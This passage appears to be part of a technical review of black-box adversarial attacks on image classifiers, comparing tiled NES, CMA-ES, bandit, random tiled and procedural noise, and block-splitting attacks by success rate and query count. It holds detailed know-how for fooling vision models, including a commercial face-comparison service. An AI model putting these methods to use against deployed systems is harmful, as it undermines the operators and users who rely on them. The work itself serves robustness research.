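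Its weakness in targeted attacks comes mostly from hard images. On Inception v3 it failed twice as often as NES and needed more queries on average, although the medians were almost equal. On VGG-16 it used fewer queries than NES. Full CMA-ES did better than both on Inception v3, with no failures and an average of 6,662 queries.

Roith and colleagues don't have a full explanation, but they suggest a possible one based on an example with two unknowns. In that example, the successful perturbations lie in a small region at the edge of the allowed range, and averaging pulls the particles away from the edge. If particles with 60% of the weight set a tile to +ε and the rest set it to −ε, the consensus value is only 0.2ε. An untargeted attack can often succeed with this weaker perturbation, while a targeted one may need nearly every tile at full strength.

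### Tiled NES in 2026 and untiled NES in 2018

The tiled NES attack of Roith and colleagues failed on 1.6% of the pictures on Inception v3. In *Prior Convictions*, the untiled NES attack of Ilyas and colleagues failed on 22.2% with the same ε and the same budget. It is tempting to credit tiling with the whole difference, but much else changed between the two experiments:

| Setting | Untiled NES, 2018 | Tiled NES, 2026 |
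|---|---|---|
| Unknowns | 268,203 | 7,500 |
| Picture width | 299 pixels | 224 pixels |
| Loss | Classification loss for the right label | Margin between the right label and the best wrong one |
| Queries per step | 100 | 50, plus one to test the result |
| Use of the estimate | Signs only | Whole estimate, scaled to unit ℓ2 length |
| Momentum | None in the update formula | Yes |

Roith and colleagues took two techniques from the first NES attack by Ilyas and colleagues: momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and a gradual reduction of the step size. That attack used only the signs of the estimate, which Roith and colleagues replaced with the scaled estimate because it gave better results in all their experiments. Momentum reuses information from earlier steps, much like the time prior in the bandit attack. In 2018, the time prior alone roughly halved the failure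 rate of NES.

Settings other than the presence of tiles can have a large effect. The NES attack of Qiu and colleagues also used tiles, with the same ε and budget on Inception v3, but failed on 13.1% of the pictures. The two tiled attacks differ by 11.5 percentage points, more than half of the 20.6 points between the attacks of 2018 and 2026. Their tile sizes also differ, but the weaker attack's use of a single direction per step is a more likely cause of the gap.

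The comparison shows that NES on tiles can be a reliable attack, and that the 22.2% from 2018 is a poor baseline for judging later methods. Measuring what the tiles contribute would require running the 2026 code on the same ImageNet pictures at full resolution. Roith and colleagues ran NES over all the pixel values only on CIFAR-10, where each image has just 3,072, and its targeted attacks there never failed. The tests that changed only the tiling found smaller effects than the drop from 22.2% to 1.6%. Tiles cut the bandit attack's failure rate under ℓ∞ by more than half and halved the average number of queries in the NES-like attack that Cheng, Dong and colleagues ran on VGG-16.

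## Random tiled noise as an attack

Several of the tiled attacks described so far fooled the classifier on many images with their first few candidates, before gaining any information about the network. The claim that tiling reduces the number of queries a search needs therefore requires separate evidence from the claim that tiled noise harms a classifier without any search. If tiled noise is harmful by itself, an attack can have a very low median query count without being a good search method.

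### One random pattern per picture

Meunier and colleagues tested whether tiled noise alone can fool a classifier. They shifted each tile of an image by +ε or −ε with equal probability, sent the result to the network once, and recorded whether the attack succeeded. They repeated this with different numbers of tiles on Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, with ε set to 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. They describe the success rate at 0.05 as "quite high". The best number of tiles per side was the same for all three networks and all four values of ε, which surprised them. Inception v3 resisted the noise better than the other two.

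Their random-sign attack, a version of diagonal CMA-ES, indicates how often random tiled noise succeeds. It starts by choosing the sign of every tile value at random, so its first candidates are random tiled patterns at full strength. With 30 tiles per side and ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 99.5% of the pictures on VGG-16, with a median of 2 queries. Two random patterns were therefore enough for about half of the pictures, so a single pattern fools the network on between a quarter and a half of them. On Inception v3 and ResNet-50, the median was 20 queries. With this many parameters, CMA-ES normally draws about 30 candidates before its first adjustment, so the successes within 20 queries were probably random too.

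Random search, which tries new patterns without adjusting them, fooled Inception v3 on about 38% of the pictures within 10,000 queries, but the median successful attack took 5 or 6 queries. If every picture had the same small chance of being misclassified under each new pattern, that median would be about 4,400. Some pictures must therefore be very fragile, while most of the others withstand thousands of patterns.

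In one experiment, 20 random patterns fooled Inception v3 on half of the pictures, while in the other, 10,000 patterns fooled it on only 38%, probably because the noise was weaker. Random search, which tried the 10,000 patterns, used the tanh version of the attack, which produces values between −ε and ε. If it draws its unknowns from a standard Gaussian distribution, the typical change is only about 0.63ε, or 0.03 instead of 0.05.

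### Tiles and averaging filters

Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels, which can cancel independent noise while leaving tiled noise intact. For example, a filter might average a 3 × 3 square of pixels. If each of the nine pixels changes by +ε or −ε independently, the change in the average has a standard deviation of ε/3. If one tile covers the whole square, all nine pixels change by the same amount, so the average also changes by ε.

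With 6-pixel tiles, 44% of filter positions fall entirely inside one tile, and the rest cross a border between tiles. Averaged over all positions, the typical change in the output is about 0.85ε, still two and a half times as large as with independent noise.

The effect depends on the filter, however. A filter that detects vertical edges might take half the difference between the pixels on its right and left. The typical change in its output is 0.71ε with independent noise but only 0.41ε with six-pixel tiles, because the two pixels usually belong to the same tile and their changes cancel. Networks learn both kinds of filter, so tiled noise won't necessarily do more harm than independent noise, though the averaging example shows how it can.

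### The effect on the loss, and whether there is a best tile size

The loss gradient g combines the effects of all the filters. To first order, random tiled noise changes the loss k · cos(g, Pg) times as much as independent noise, where Pg is the tiled gradient. The same factor applies to a tiled step in an evolution strategy and to the improvement in a gradient estimate from tiling, so the two claims about tiling have the same explanation.

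Even a factor of 2.1, the value for 6-pixel tiles and ρ = 0.1, can make a large difference to a single try. Suppose the loss on a picture has to rise by three standard deviations of independent noise before the label changes. Independent noise would change the label about once in 740 tries, and tiled noise about once in 13. To first order, half of all patterns still lower the loss, which is one reason a single try often fails.

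The formula predicts a best tile size only if distant gradient values tend to have opposite signs. If the correlations between pixels are zero or positive, larger tiles never reduce the factor, and it levels off. Suppose the gradient consists of 6 × 6 blocks, each filled with either +1 or −1. Tiles of 6 pixels that match the blocks give a factor of 6. If the signs of the blocks are random, 12-pixel tiles also give 6 on average. If the signs alternate like a chessboard, the gradient sums to zero over every 12-pixel tile, so the noise has no first-order effect.

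The correlations that Sahu and colleagues measured within a 9 × 9 window don't extend far enough to show whether there is a best tile size. A different kind of experiment suggests that there is, but that it isn't sharply defined. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) added noise of one spatial frequency, or fineness, at a time to ImageNet pictures and measured how well 14 people and 76 networks recognised them. Earlier studies had found that the noise that disturbs people covers a range of about one octave, a doubling of frequency. The range for the networks was two to four times as wide, so patterns whose scales differ by a factor of four or more can disturb the same network.

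Meunier and colleagues' results also suggest a broad optimum for the number of tiles. Their random-sign attack had a lower median query count with 30 tiles per side than with 50 on all three networks. But the Cauchy (1+1) strategy needed a median of 8 queries with 30 tiles and 4 with 50 on VGG-16, and random search did about equally well with either.

The first-order formula explains why the best number of tiles would be the same for every ε, since ε multiplies the effect of all tile sizes equally, but it doesn't explain why that number would be the same for three networks unless their gradients have similar patterns of correlation. The networks also match in tiles per side rather than in pixels, since a grid of 30 tiles per side has 10-pixel tiles on Inception v3 and tiles of 7 or 8 pixels on the other two. If filter width determined the best tile size, that size should be the same in pixels.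 A scale tied to the objects in the picture fits the results better, although an experiment with widely spaced tile counts could miss a difference in the best count between networks.

### Procedural noise

Researchers had already found that noise with some structure does more harm than independent noise. In *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González (2018) used procedural noise, which graphics programs generate to imitate natural textures. They tried Perlin noise, which, like tiled noise, starts from random choices on a coarse grid, but blends smoothly between the grid points instead of copying one value across a square. They passed it through a sine function to turn it into winding bands. They also tried Gabor noise, a sum of small striped blobs in random places.

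The experiment applied 1,000 patterns of each kind to 5,000 ImageNet pictures, with ε set to 16/255 of the brightness range, or about 0.063. For comparison, it also used 10,000 patterns that changed every pixel value independently by +ε or −ε. The table gives the percentage of pictures that the network misclassified with at least one pattern, including those it misclassified without any.

| Network | Perlin, 1,000 patterns | Gabor, 1,000 patterns | Independent, 10,000 patterns | No noise |
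|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 98.3 | 97.7 | 57.1 | 29.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 55.7 | 25.9 |
| Inception v3 | 93.6 | 89.2 | 46.8 | 22.3 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 87.0 | 81.1 | 38.7 | 20.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 79.4 | 72.7 | 37.5 | 20.1 |

Single patterns differed just as clearly by noise type. On Inception v3, the median independent pattern raised the error rate from 22.3% to 27.0%, the median Gabor pattern to 49.1% and the median Perlin pattern to 57.7%. The best Perlin pattern reached 73.2%, while the best of the 10,000 independent patterns reached only 27.9%. As in the tiled random search, the images fell into two groups, one that was easily misclassified under procedural noise and one that the noise hardly affected.

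These results also give a rough baseline for the tiled random search, which Meunier and colleagues did not repeat without tiles. Of the pictures that Inception v3 classified correctly without noise, 10,000 independent patterns fooled it on about 32%. The tiled search fooled it on 38% with noise that was probably half as strong.

Wider stripes made Gabor noise more effective on every network, while thinner bands made Perlin noise more effective on the networks without adversarial training. Co and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of noise have notably different characteristics. They could also search efficiently because each kind of noise had only four parameters to choose. Their best attacks averaged fewer than 10 queries per success.

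Yan, Deng and colleagues (2021) report in *On Procedural Adversarial Noise Attack And Defense* that Simplex noise, a variant of Perlin noise, and Worley noise, which resembles a pattern of cells, beat earlier procedural attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (December 2025), Song, Kim and colleagues added Perlin noise, reduced to its signs, to 999 pictures of vehicles. The accuracy score of YOLOv5, a convolutional object detector, fell from 0.289 to 0.164. They didn't test independent noise of the same strength, so the experiment can't show how much the noise's structure contributed to the drop.

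Zhang and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of structure. They compared independent noise with noise in which every pixel in a row changes by the same +ε or −ε, and the row noise consistently had a higher average success rate across ten convolutional networks. But the row noise also had the same sign in all three colour channels, while the independent noise had a separately chosen sign for each. Part of the advantage could therefore come from changing brightness instead of colour.

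### Why Inception v3 is more resistant

Meunier and colleagues suggest that Inception v3 resists tiled noise because its blocks apply filters of several sizes in parallel, some of which may respond less to the tiles. This is possible, but the blocks join the filters' outputs instead of averaging them, so a sensitive filter's response still reaches the next layer. The blocks also come after ordinary 3 × 3 filters and pooling have reduced the picture from 299 positions per side to 35. At that resolution, a 6-pixel tile is smaller than the spacing between two positions.

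Inception v3 is also more resistant to noise without tiles. In the experiment by Co and colleagues, independent noise fooled VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on about 40% of the pictures they had otherwise classified correctly, and Inception v3 on 32%. Networks with lower error rates on ordinary pictures also withstood noise better, so the difference may be due to general accuracy rather than filter sizes.

The difference between Inception v3 and ResNet-50 is also inconsistent across the tiled attacks. With 30 tiles per side, the random-sign attack needed a median of 20 queries on both networks. With 50, it needed 38 on Inception v3 and 62 on ResNet-50. Training two otherwise identical networks, one with mixed filter sizes and one without, would properly test whether filter sizes explain the difference.

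### Vision transformers and recent models

There appears to be no published test of random tiled noise on a vision transformer, or on any image model released in 2025 or 2026. Recent experiments with random noise usually change each pixel independently. For example, *Beyond False Stability* (2026) adds such noise to the inputs of CLIP models, which match pictures with text, to defend against adversarial examples. In its tests, a large vision transformer's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only gradually as the noise became stronger.

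Tiled noise is mostly low-frequency. On a scale from 0, for a uniform tint, to π, for a pattern that alternates at every pixel, about 80% of the power of 6-pixel tiled noise lies below π/3 in both directions. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Extremely Large Kernel ConvNets on Robustness* (2024) found that high-frequency noise harmed a ResNet most, while a vision transformer did worse against low frequencies. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports a similar division for adversarial examples. Both results indirectly suggest that tiled noise might work better against transformers than against convolutional networks.

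By contrast, *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that, at the strongest setting, a white-box attack on the transformer ViT-S/16 was more effective when restricted to high frequencies than to low ones. The network still classified 56.2% of the pictures correctly under the low-frequency attack, but only 23.4% under the high-frequency one.

Noise tests can also exaggerate the harm from high frequencies. *The Shape of Events* (2026) describes a common test that filters Gaussian noise to a single frequency band. Noise centred at 0.95π reduced the accuracy of the paper's baseline network by 29.6 percentage points. But if the bands are rings of equal width and the noise isn't rescaled, the ring at 0.95π contains about six times as much power as the one at 0.15π.

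Tiles might do more harm to a transformer when they line up with its fixed patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, compared the transformer DeiT-small with a ResNet-50 trained in the same way. A white-box attack that could rewrite a single 16 × 16 patch fooled the transformer on 61.5% of the pictures and the ResNet on 30.6%. When the attack used a random position that could straddle several patches, its success rate on the transformer fell to 47.9%. But when the researchers damaged 160 of the 196 patches with ordinary corruptions such as noise or blur, the transformer failed on 22.1% of the pictures and the ResNet on 43.4%. Random tiled noise is more like these corruptions than like an optimised patch, so transformers may resist it well.

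Alignment matters less when the attack is stronger. In *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components*, Croce and Hein (2022) found that aligned patches raised the loss of an ordinary DeiT-small much more than patches centred on the corners of the grid, but the network misclassified every image either way. On XCiT, a transformer that also contains convolutions, patches centred on the corners worked slightly better than aligned ones. Adversarially trained networks showed no clear pattern.

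These attacks could choose every pixel in the patch, while a tile has only one value per colour channel. If 16-pixel tiles line up with 16-pixel patches, each patch changes by a uniform tint. DeiT-small uses a linear map to turn each patch into 384 numbers, and a tint can move these numbers in only three fixed directions, one for each colour channel. If the attacker shifts the grid by 8 pixels horizontally and vertically, each patch contains parts of four tiles and can change in up to 12 directions. Lining up tiles of this size with the patches could therefore weaken the noise.

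## The trade-off between tile size and attack strength

Larger tiles shorten the search, but they rule out every perturbation that varies within a tile. If the tiles are too large, some images cannot be attacked successfully within the limit on perturbation size, however many queries the attacker makes.

### The strength ceiling

Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, a one-step sign attack with the true gradient raises the loss, to first order, by

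ε · Σ|gᵢ|

An attacker with tiles does best by moving each tile by ε in the direction of its sum Sₜ, which raises the loss by

ε · Σ|Sₜ|

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so tiling can't increase the best possible rise. It leaves that rise unchanged only if no tile contains gradient entries of opposite signs. In the earlier 4 × 4 example, the untiled attacker gains 24ε and the attacker with 2 × 2 tiles gains 20ε. A single tile over the whole picture gains only 12ε, because the sums of the 2 × 2 tiles partly cancel each other.

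Merging tiles therefore never raises the maximum gain. But a coarser grid can have a higher maximum than a finer one if its tiles can't be made by merging the finer grid's tiles. Take a row of six pixels with gradient entries +1, +1, +1, −1, −1 and −1. Two tiles of three pixels gain 6ε, while three tiles of two pixels gain only 4ε, because the middle tile contains both signs. A grid of 30 tiles per side can't be made by merging tiles from a grid of 50 per side either, so it can have the higher maximum on a particular picture, although it usually won't.

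A lemma in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues, 2023) converts the ceiling into the smallest ε that can succeed. It applies to a linear classifier and any restricted set of perturbations in which each perturbation has the same norm as its vector of unknowns, as tiled perturbations do under ℓ∞. The smallest ε is the change in score that the attacker needs, divided by Σ|Sₜ|. If the attacker needs a change of 1.2 in the 4 × 4 example, the smallest ε is 0.05 without tiles, 0.06 with 2 × 2 tiles and 0.1 with a single tile.

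Under an ℓ2 limit, the largest possible rise is ε times the length of g without tiles and ε times the length of the tiled gradient Pg with them, so tiling keeps a share of the rise exactly equal to cos(g, Pg). Under ℓ∞, the share is about equal to this cosine if the gradient entries and the tile sums are both roughly normally distributed. In the 4 × 4 example, the ℓ∞ share is 20/24, or 0.83, and the cosine is 0.85. For 6-pixel tiles and ρ = 0.1, the cosine is 0.35, so a perfect tiled attack with ε = 0.05 is about as strong as a perfect untiled one with ε = 0.018, which is often still strong enough to succeed against an ordinary network.

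Godfrey and colleagues also measured how much an attack weakens when it can change fewer dimensions. They ran projected gradient descent, with full access to the gradient, against a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet images, and let it change only a random selection of pixel values. The success rate depended only on ε times the share of values the attack could change under ℓ∞, and on ε times the square root of that share under ℓ2. Success fell markedly only when the share dropped below about 10%.

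Under an ℓ∞ limit, using tiles weakens an attack less than changing only some of the pixel values, because every pixel still changes. An attacker who may change one pixel value in 36 by up to 0.05 is about as strong as an unrestricted attacker with an ε of 0.0014, a third of a brightness step. With 6-pixel tiles, the number of unknowns is the same, but the equivalent ε is 0.018, or four and a half steps. Even if neighbouring gradient values were unrelated, it would be about two steps.

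*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) builds on the success of black-box attacks in small subspaces and looks for a theoretical reason why these subspaces so often contain adversarial examples. Neither paper measures the maximum strength of tiled attacks. Anyone with a copy of the network could do so by running projected gradient descent on the tile values at several tile lengths.

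### How the best tile length depends on the budget

A black-box attacker rarely reaches the ceiling, because the queries run out first. If the attacker estimates one gradient from q perpendicular tiled directions, the estimate's similarity to the true gradient is about

cos(g, Pg) · min(1, √(qk²/D))

As long as q is smaller than the number of unknowns, D/k², this is the same as the earlier formula for a tiled estimate, and larger tiles help, or at least do no harm, if the correlations between gradient values aren't negative. Once q reaches the number of unknowns, the attacker knows Pg completely. Making the tiles larger after that only moves Pg further from g. The turning point is at

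k = √(D/q)

For a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, D = 150,528, and with 2,000 directions the turning point is near k = 9.

The table uses an invented gradient to illustrate the shape of the curve, giving the similarity to the true gradient for several budgets. In this example, the correlation between two gradient values halves with every pixel of distance, counted across and down, so direct neighbours have a correlation of 0.5 and diagonal neighbours 0.25.

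| Tile length | Unknowns | cos(g, Pg) | 100 directions | 2,000 directions | 20,000 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150,528 | 1 | 0.026 | 0.115 | 0.365 |
| 2 | 37,632 | 0.75 | 0.039 | 0.173 | 0.547 |
| 4 | 9,408 | 0.52 | 0.053 | 0.238 | 0.516 |
| 8 | 2,352 | 0.31 | 0.064 | 0.288 | 0.313 |
| 16 | 588 | 0.17 | 0.071 | 0.172 | 0.172 |
| 32 | 147 | 0.09 | 0.074 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| 56 | 48 | 0.05 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

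With 100 directions, tile lengths between 8 and 32 pixels work about equally well. With 20,000 directions, the best tile length is between 2 and 4 pixels, and attacks with 16-pixel tiles do worse than attacks without tiles.

The turning point is less sharp if the directions are random and the attacker averages them, as in NES. According to the error formula of Cheng, Dong and colleagues, an attacker with as many random directions as unknowns recovers only about half of the squared length of Pg. With 2,000 such directions and the invented gradient, the best tile length drops from almost 9 pixels to 5 or 6, and the similarity at the best length drops from 0.29 to 0.22.

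Li and colleagues prove a formula of the same form for attacks that see only labels. It multiplies the share of the gradient's length inside the subspace by √(q/n), for q queries and n unknowns, and by a constant below 1. In their experiments, subspaces with a sixteenth of the dimensions kept a share of 0.5. Tiles 4 pixels wide have the same number of unknowns and keep a share of 0.52 in the invented example, so the example is plausible. They state that using such a subspace raises the similarity for 100 queries from about 0.02 to about 0.06. Their formula gives only a doubling, to about 0.04, because the square root grows fourfold but the subspace keeps only half of the gradient's length.

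### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one estimate at one point, but attacks spread their queries over many steps, so the right value of q isn't obvious. The untiled NES attack on Inception v3 used 100 queries per step, or 50 pairs. Setting q = 50 gives tiles 73 pixels wide, about four per side, while counting the whole budget of 10,000 queries, or 5,000 pairs, gives tiles about 7 pixels wide.

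A sensible value lies in between, because old measurements stay useful for a while, but those from the start of the attack give little information about the gradient at the end. Ilyas and colleagues chose a tile length of 6 pixels by grid search, and this length is close to the figure for the whole budget. They don't report results for the other tile lengths, so some may have worked almost as well.

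Similarity also measures only how fast the loss rises. An attack that adds up thousands of poor estimates can still end near the best tiled perturbation, and its success then depends on how strong that perturbation is. Coarse tiles should therefore save queries on easy images, where the label changes long before the attack has explored the whole grid. Fine tiles should work better on hard images if the query budget is large enough.

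### Thirty or fifty tiles per side on ImageNet

The table compares Meunier and colleagues' untargeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 with 30 and 50 tiles per side (tiles about 10 and 6 pixels wide). The last two columns count each failed attack as using the full budget of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success, 30 | Success, 50 | Average, successes, 30 | Average, successes, 50 | Average, all, 30 | Average, all, 50 |
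|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (1+1) | 87.6% | 92.8% | 581 | 661 | 1,749 | 1,333 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 95.2% | 97.3% | 466 | 510 | 924 | 766 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 97.2% | 98.7% | 533 | 623 | 798 | 745 |
| Full CMA-ES | 98.9% | 99.2% | 589 | 630 | 693 | 705 |
| Random signs | 97.7% | 97.4% | 424 | 485 | 644 | 732 |
| Bandit | 95.3% | 95.1% | 1,007 | 995 | 1,430 | 1,436 |

The first four attacks succeeded more often on the finer grid, but their successful runs took more queries on average. When failed runs are included, the two (1+1) strategies and diagonal CMA-ES used fewer queries on the finer grid. Full CMA-ES succeeded on three more images per thousand there and used slightly more queries overall.

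The bandit attack and the random-sign variant did slightly worse with 50 tiles. With 10,000 pictures, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points could be chance, and the improvement for full CMA-ES is only a little more convincing. The bandit attack's near-tie is roughly consistent with the formula, which gives a turning point of about 41 tiles per side for 5,000 pairs of queries, between the two grid sizes.

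Switching to the margin loss reduced the benefit of smaller tiles. It raised the success rate of the Cauchy strategy from 97.2% to 98.8% and that of full CMA-ES from 99.2% to 99.4%, while the random-sign variant stayed at 98.0%. Some of the images that the Cauchy strategy missed with 30 tiles could therefore be attacked successfully with that grid, and it missed them because of the way it searched.

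On ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the coarser grid was better. Success rates were at least 98.8% with either grid, so smaller tiles could add few successes. With failures counted as 10,000 queries, the Cauchy strategy, both forms of CMA-ES and the random-sign variant all needed fewer queries on average with 30 tiles than with 50, on both networks. On ResNet-50, the random-sign variant averaged 532 queries with 30 tiles and 692 with 50, while full CMA-ES averaged 266 and 270. A few failures can change which grid has the lower average. On VGG-16, the Cauchy strategy's successful attacks averaged 86 queries with 30 tiles and 67 with 50, but it failed on 0.3% of the pictures with 50 tiles and on none with 30. Counting those failures adds 30 queries to the 50-tile average, making it higher than the 30-tile average.

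The tile sizes that work better on the three networks differ less in pixels than in tiles per side. Because Inception v3 takes larger images, its better grid has 6-pixel tiles, close to the 7- or 8-pixel tiles in the better grid for the other two.

These experiments don't make clear why the coarser grid needs fewer queries. Random tiled noise fools ResNet-50 and VGG-16 so often that many attacks end within the first few dozen queries. A grid that makes this noise more effective lowers the average number of queries even if the search that follows is no faster. Separating the two effects would require query counts for images that survive the first batch of candidates, and comparing search speed would require query counts for images on which the attack succeeds with both grids. Meunier and colleagues report neither. They also didn't run their evolution strategies on ImageNet without tiles or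 with tiles much larger than 10 pixels, where the formula predicts much bigger losses.

### Smaller perturbation limits

The limit that tiling puts on attack strength should matter more when ε is small. The first-order rise in loss is proportional to ε, so an attack at ε = 0.05 has more strength than it needs on many images, but an attack at 0.01 does on far fewer. With 6-pixel tiles and ρ = 0.1, even the best tiled perturbation at ε = 0.01 raises the loss only about as much, to first order, as the best untiled one at ε = 0.0035, which is less than one brightness step.

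Meunier and colleagues tested attacks on Inception v3 under three limits on perturbation size. They used 50 tiles per side at every limit for their own attacks and the bandit attack. The parsimonious attack splits its squares into smaller ones as it runs, which raises the maximum strength it can reach.

| ε | Success, full CMA-ES | Success, parsimonious | Success, bandit | Average, all, CMA-ES | Average, all, parsimonious |
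|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.2% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 705 | 861 |
| 0.03 | 96.7% | 95.7% | 92.7% | 1,211 | 1,487 |
| 0.01 | 80.4% | 80.3% | 72.9% | 3,505 | 3,660 |

(At ε = 0.05, the paper gives slightly different figures for the parsimonious attack in its main comparison.)

With failed attacks included, full CMA-ES used 18% fewer queries than the parsimonious attack at ε = 0.05 and 19% fewer at 0.03, but only 4% fewer at 0.01. A fixed grid that becomes too weak at small ε would produce this pattern. The grid can't explain everything, however, because the bandit attack used the same number of tiles as CMA-ES and its success rate still fell further behind, from 4.1 percentage points at 0.05 to 7.5 at 0.01. The Cauchy strategy, also on 50 tiles, dropped to 72.1% at 0.01, just below the bandit attack. Full CMA-ES fooled the network on 80.4% of the pictures with those tiles, so the other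 two attacks missed many pictures that could have been fooled with the same grid.

A run with 30 tiles at ε = 0.01 would directly test whether a ceiling on success rates hides the effect of tile size at ε = 0.05. If it does, the coarser grid should reduce the success rate of full CMA-ES at ε = 0.01 by much more than the 0.3 points seen at ε = 0.05.

### An adversarially trained network

The clearest evidence of a ceiling comes from CIFAR-10. Meunier and colleagues trained a WideResNet on adversarial examples and attacked it on 1,000 images, with ε set to 8 of 256 brightness levels and a limit of 20,000 queries. Tiles are 3 or 4 pixels wide when there are 10 per side, and 1 or 2 pixels wide when there are 20.

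| Attack | Success, 10 tiles | Success, 20 tiles | Success, untiled | Average, successes, 10 tiles | Average, successes, 20 tiles | Average, successes, untiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 30.4% | 40.2% | 40.2% | 363 | 1,676 | 2,311 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 30.5% | 31.3% | 34.7% | 395 | 624 | 1,379 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 29.5% | 30.5% | 31.7% | 429 | 902 | 1,865 |
| Bandit | 29.1% | 33.8% | 34.8% | 1,429 | 1,802 | 1,993 |

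Even without tiles, there are only 3,072 unknowns and the query budget is several times larger, so smaller tiles should not reduce success. They didn't for these four attacks. With 10 tiles per side, all four had success rates between 29% and 31%, although they search in very different ways, which suggests that tile size limited their success. With 20 tiles per side, the rates ranged from 30.5% to 40.2%, so the quality of the search made a difference.

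Attacks on an adversarially trained network have little strength to spare, which is probably why tile size matters much more here than on ImageNet. The tiles are also larger relative to the image. On Inception v3, a grid with ten tiles per side would have tiles 30 pixels wide.

For full CMA-ES, the average number of queries per solved picture rose more than fourfold from 10 tiles to 20, but harder pictures, rather than smaller tiles, could account for the whole increase. The finer grid solved 98 more pictures. If the attack still spent 363 queries on each of the first 304, the extra pictures would have needed about 5,700 each, well within the budget. The step from 20 tiles to none is a fairer comparison because the success rate stayed the same. The average rose by 38% in that step, while the number of unknowns grew by a factor of 2.6. Counting failures as 20,000 queries, 20 tiles was the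 best of the three settings, at about 12,600 queries per picture, compared with 14,000 for 10 tiles and 12,900 without tiles.

The paper's white-box attack, projected gradient descent with 20 steps, succeeded on only 36% of the pictures, fewer than full CMA-ES or the parsimonious attack, which reached 42%. It must have missed some pictures that can be attacked successfully, so its success rate can't serve as the upper limit for untiled attacks, although a white-box attack should provide one. The difference between 40.2% and 42% could be due to chance with 1,000 pictures.

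### Later searches for the best size

No later experiment appears to vary the size of copied tiles over a wide range while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. The tiled attacks of Roith and colleagues and of Qiu and colleagues use different grids, but they differ in too many other settings to compare tile sizes. The closest evidence comes from attacks that reduce the number of unknowns in other ways.

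Willmott and colleagues repeat a small pattern across the picture and describe the same trade-off, in which a smaller pattern is quicker to optimise but more rigid. Their targeted attacks needed larger patterns, but also had a budget of millions of queries instead of tens of thousands. The harder goal and the larger budget both favour a pattern with more values to optimise, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

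*Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) directly studies the size of the search subspace in attacks that use only the classifier's output labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive a lower bound on the similarity between the estimated and true gradients. Shrinking the subspace raises this bound by reducing the number of dimensions but lowers it by keeping less of the gradient, so they argue that an intermediate size is best.

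To find the best resolution, their program generates search directions at a low resolution and enlarges them smoothly to 224 × 224 pixels. It keeps doubling the low resolution as long as this improves the average result on ten validation pictures after 1,000 queries. Against a ResNet-18, the best resolution was 28 × 28 on all four datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA (celebrity faces). This would correspond to 8-pixel tiles in a tiled attack.

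The agreement is less impressive than it looks because Zhang and colleagues enlarged the MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures to 224 pixels before attacking them. MNIST digits are originally 28 pixels wide and CIFAR-10 pictures 32, so the best search space for these two datasets has about as much detail as the original pictures. Only ImageNet and CelebA show a real reduction in detail. The true optimum could also lie well to either side of 28, since each resolution is twice the one before.

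Against a commercial face-comparison service, the best resolution was 56 × 56, equivalent to 4-pixel tiles. Zhang and colleagues also report that the best resolution varies with network architecture. An attacker who can make extra queries therefore has reason to test a few sizes on the actual target. The result will depend on the number of queries used for the test, and the attacker will tend to choose larger tiles after 1,000 queries than after 10,000.

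## Refining the grid and moving the squares

A fixed grid limits the strength of a tiled attack, and the best tile size depends on the query budget. Instead of choosing one size, an attacker can start with large squares and shrink them during the attack. An attack that can place squares anywhere in the picture, not just on a grid, needs fewer queries than attacks that use fixed tiles, although it also differs from them in other ways.

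### Splitting blocks into four

In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song start from the linear approximation behind the one-step sign attack. If the loss is linear, the best perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit has every value at +ε or −ε. They also ran projected gradient descent until it converged on CIFAR-10, and most of the changes it found were at one of these two extremes. Their attack therefore uses no other values. Every block of pixels starts at −ε in each colour channel, and the search decides which blocks to switch to +ε:

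1. Measure, with one query per block, how much the switch would raise the loss.
2. Take the block with the largest gain and measure it again, since other switches may have changed it. If the gain is positive and still the largest, switch the block. If another block now has a larger gain, put this one back in the list with its new value.
3. When no block in the list has a positive gain, go through the +ε blocks in the same way and switch back any that do better at −ε.
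4. Split every block into four, keep the signs, and start again.

The program works through the blocks in batches of 64, so that it doesn't spend hundreds of queries before making its first change.

Step 2 saves queries if the gain from switching a block never grows as other blocks switch. A block whose old gain is below the leader's new gain then can't overtake the leader, so the attacker doesn't need to measure that block again. Functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. If the loss were linear, the gain would be 2ε times the sum of the gradient over the block, regardless of the other blocks. Real losses aren't linear, and the paper gives a two-pixel counterexample to submodularity, in which raising the second pixel gains 0.57 while the first is low but 1.43 once the first is high.

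For a non-negative submodular function, a full local search guarantees at least a third of the best possible value, either with the signs it finds or with all of them reversed. The paper extends this guarantee to approximately submodular functions, but the correction can grow with the number of pairs of blocks, so even small departures from submodularity can make the bound useless. The attack also does only one round of switching at each block size instead of continuing until nothing improves. A test on 100 CIFAR-10 images is better evidence for local search, which reached a slightly higher loss than white-box projected gradient descent.

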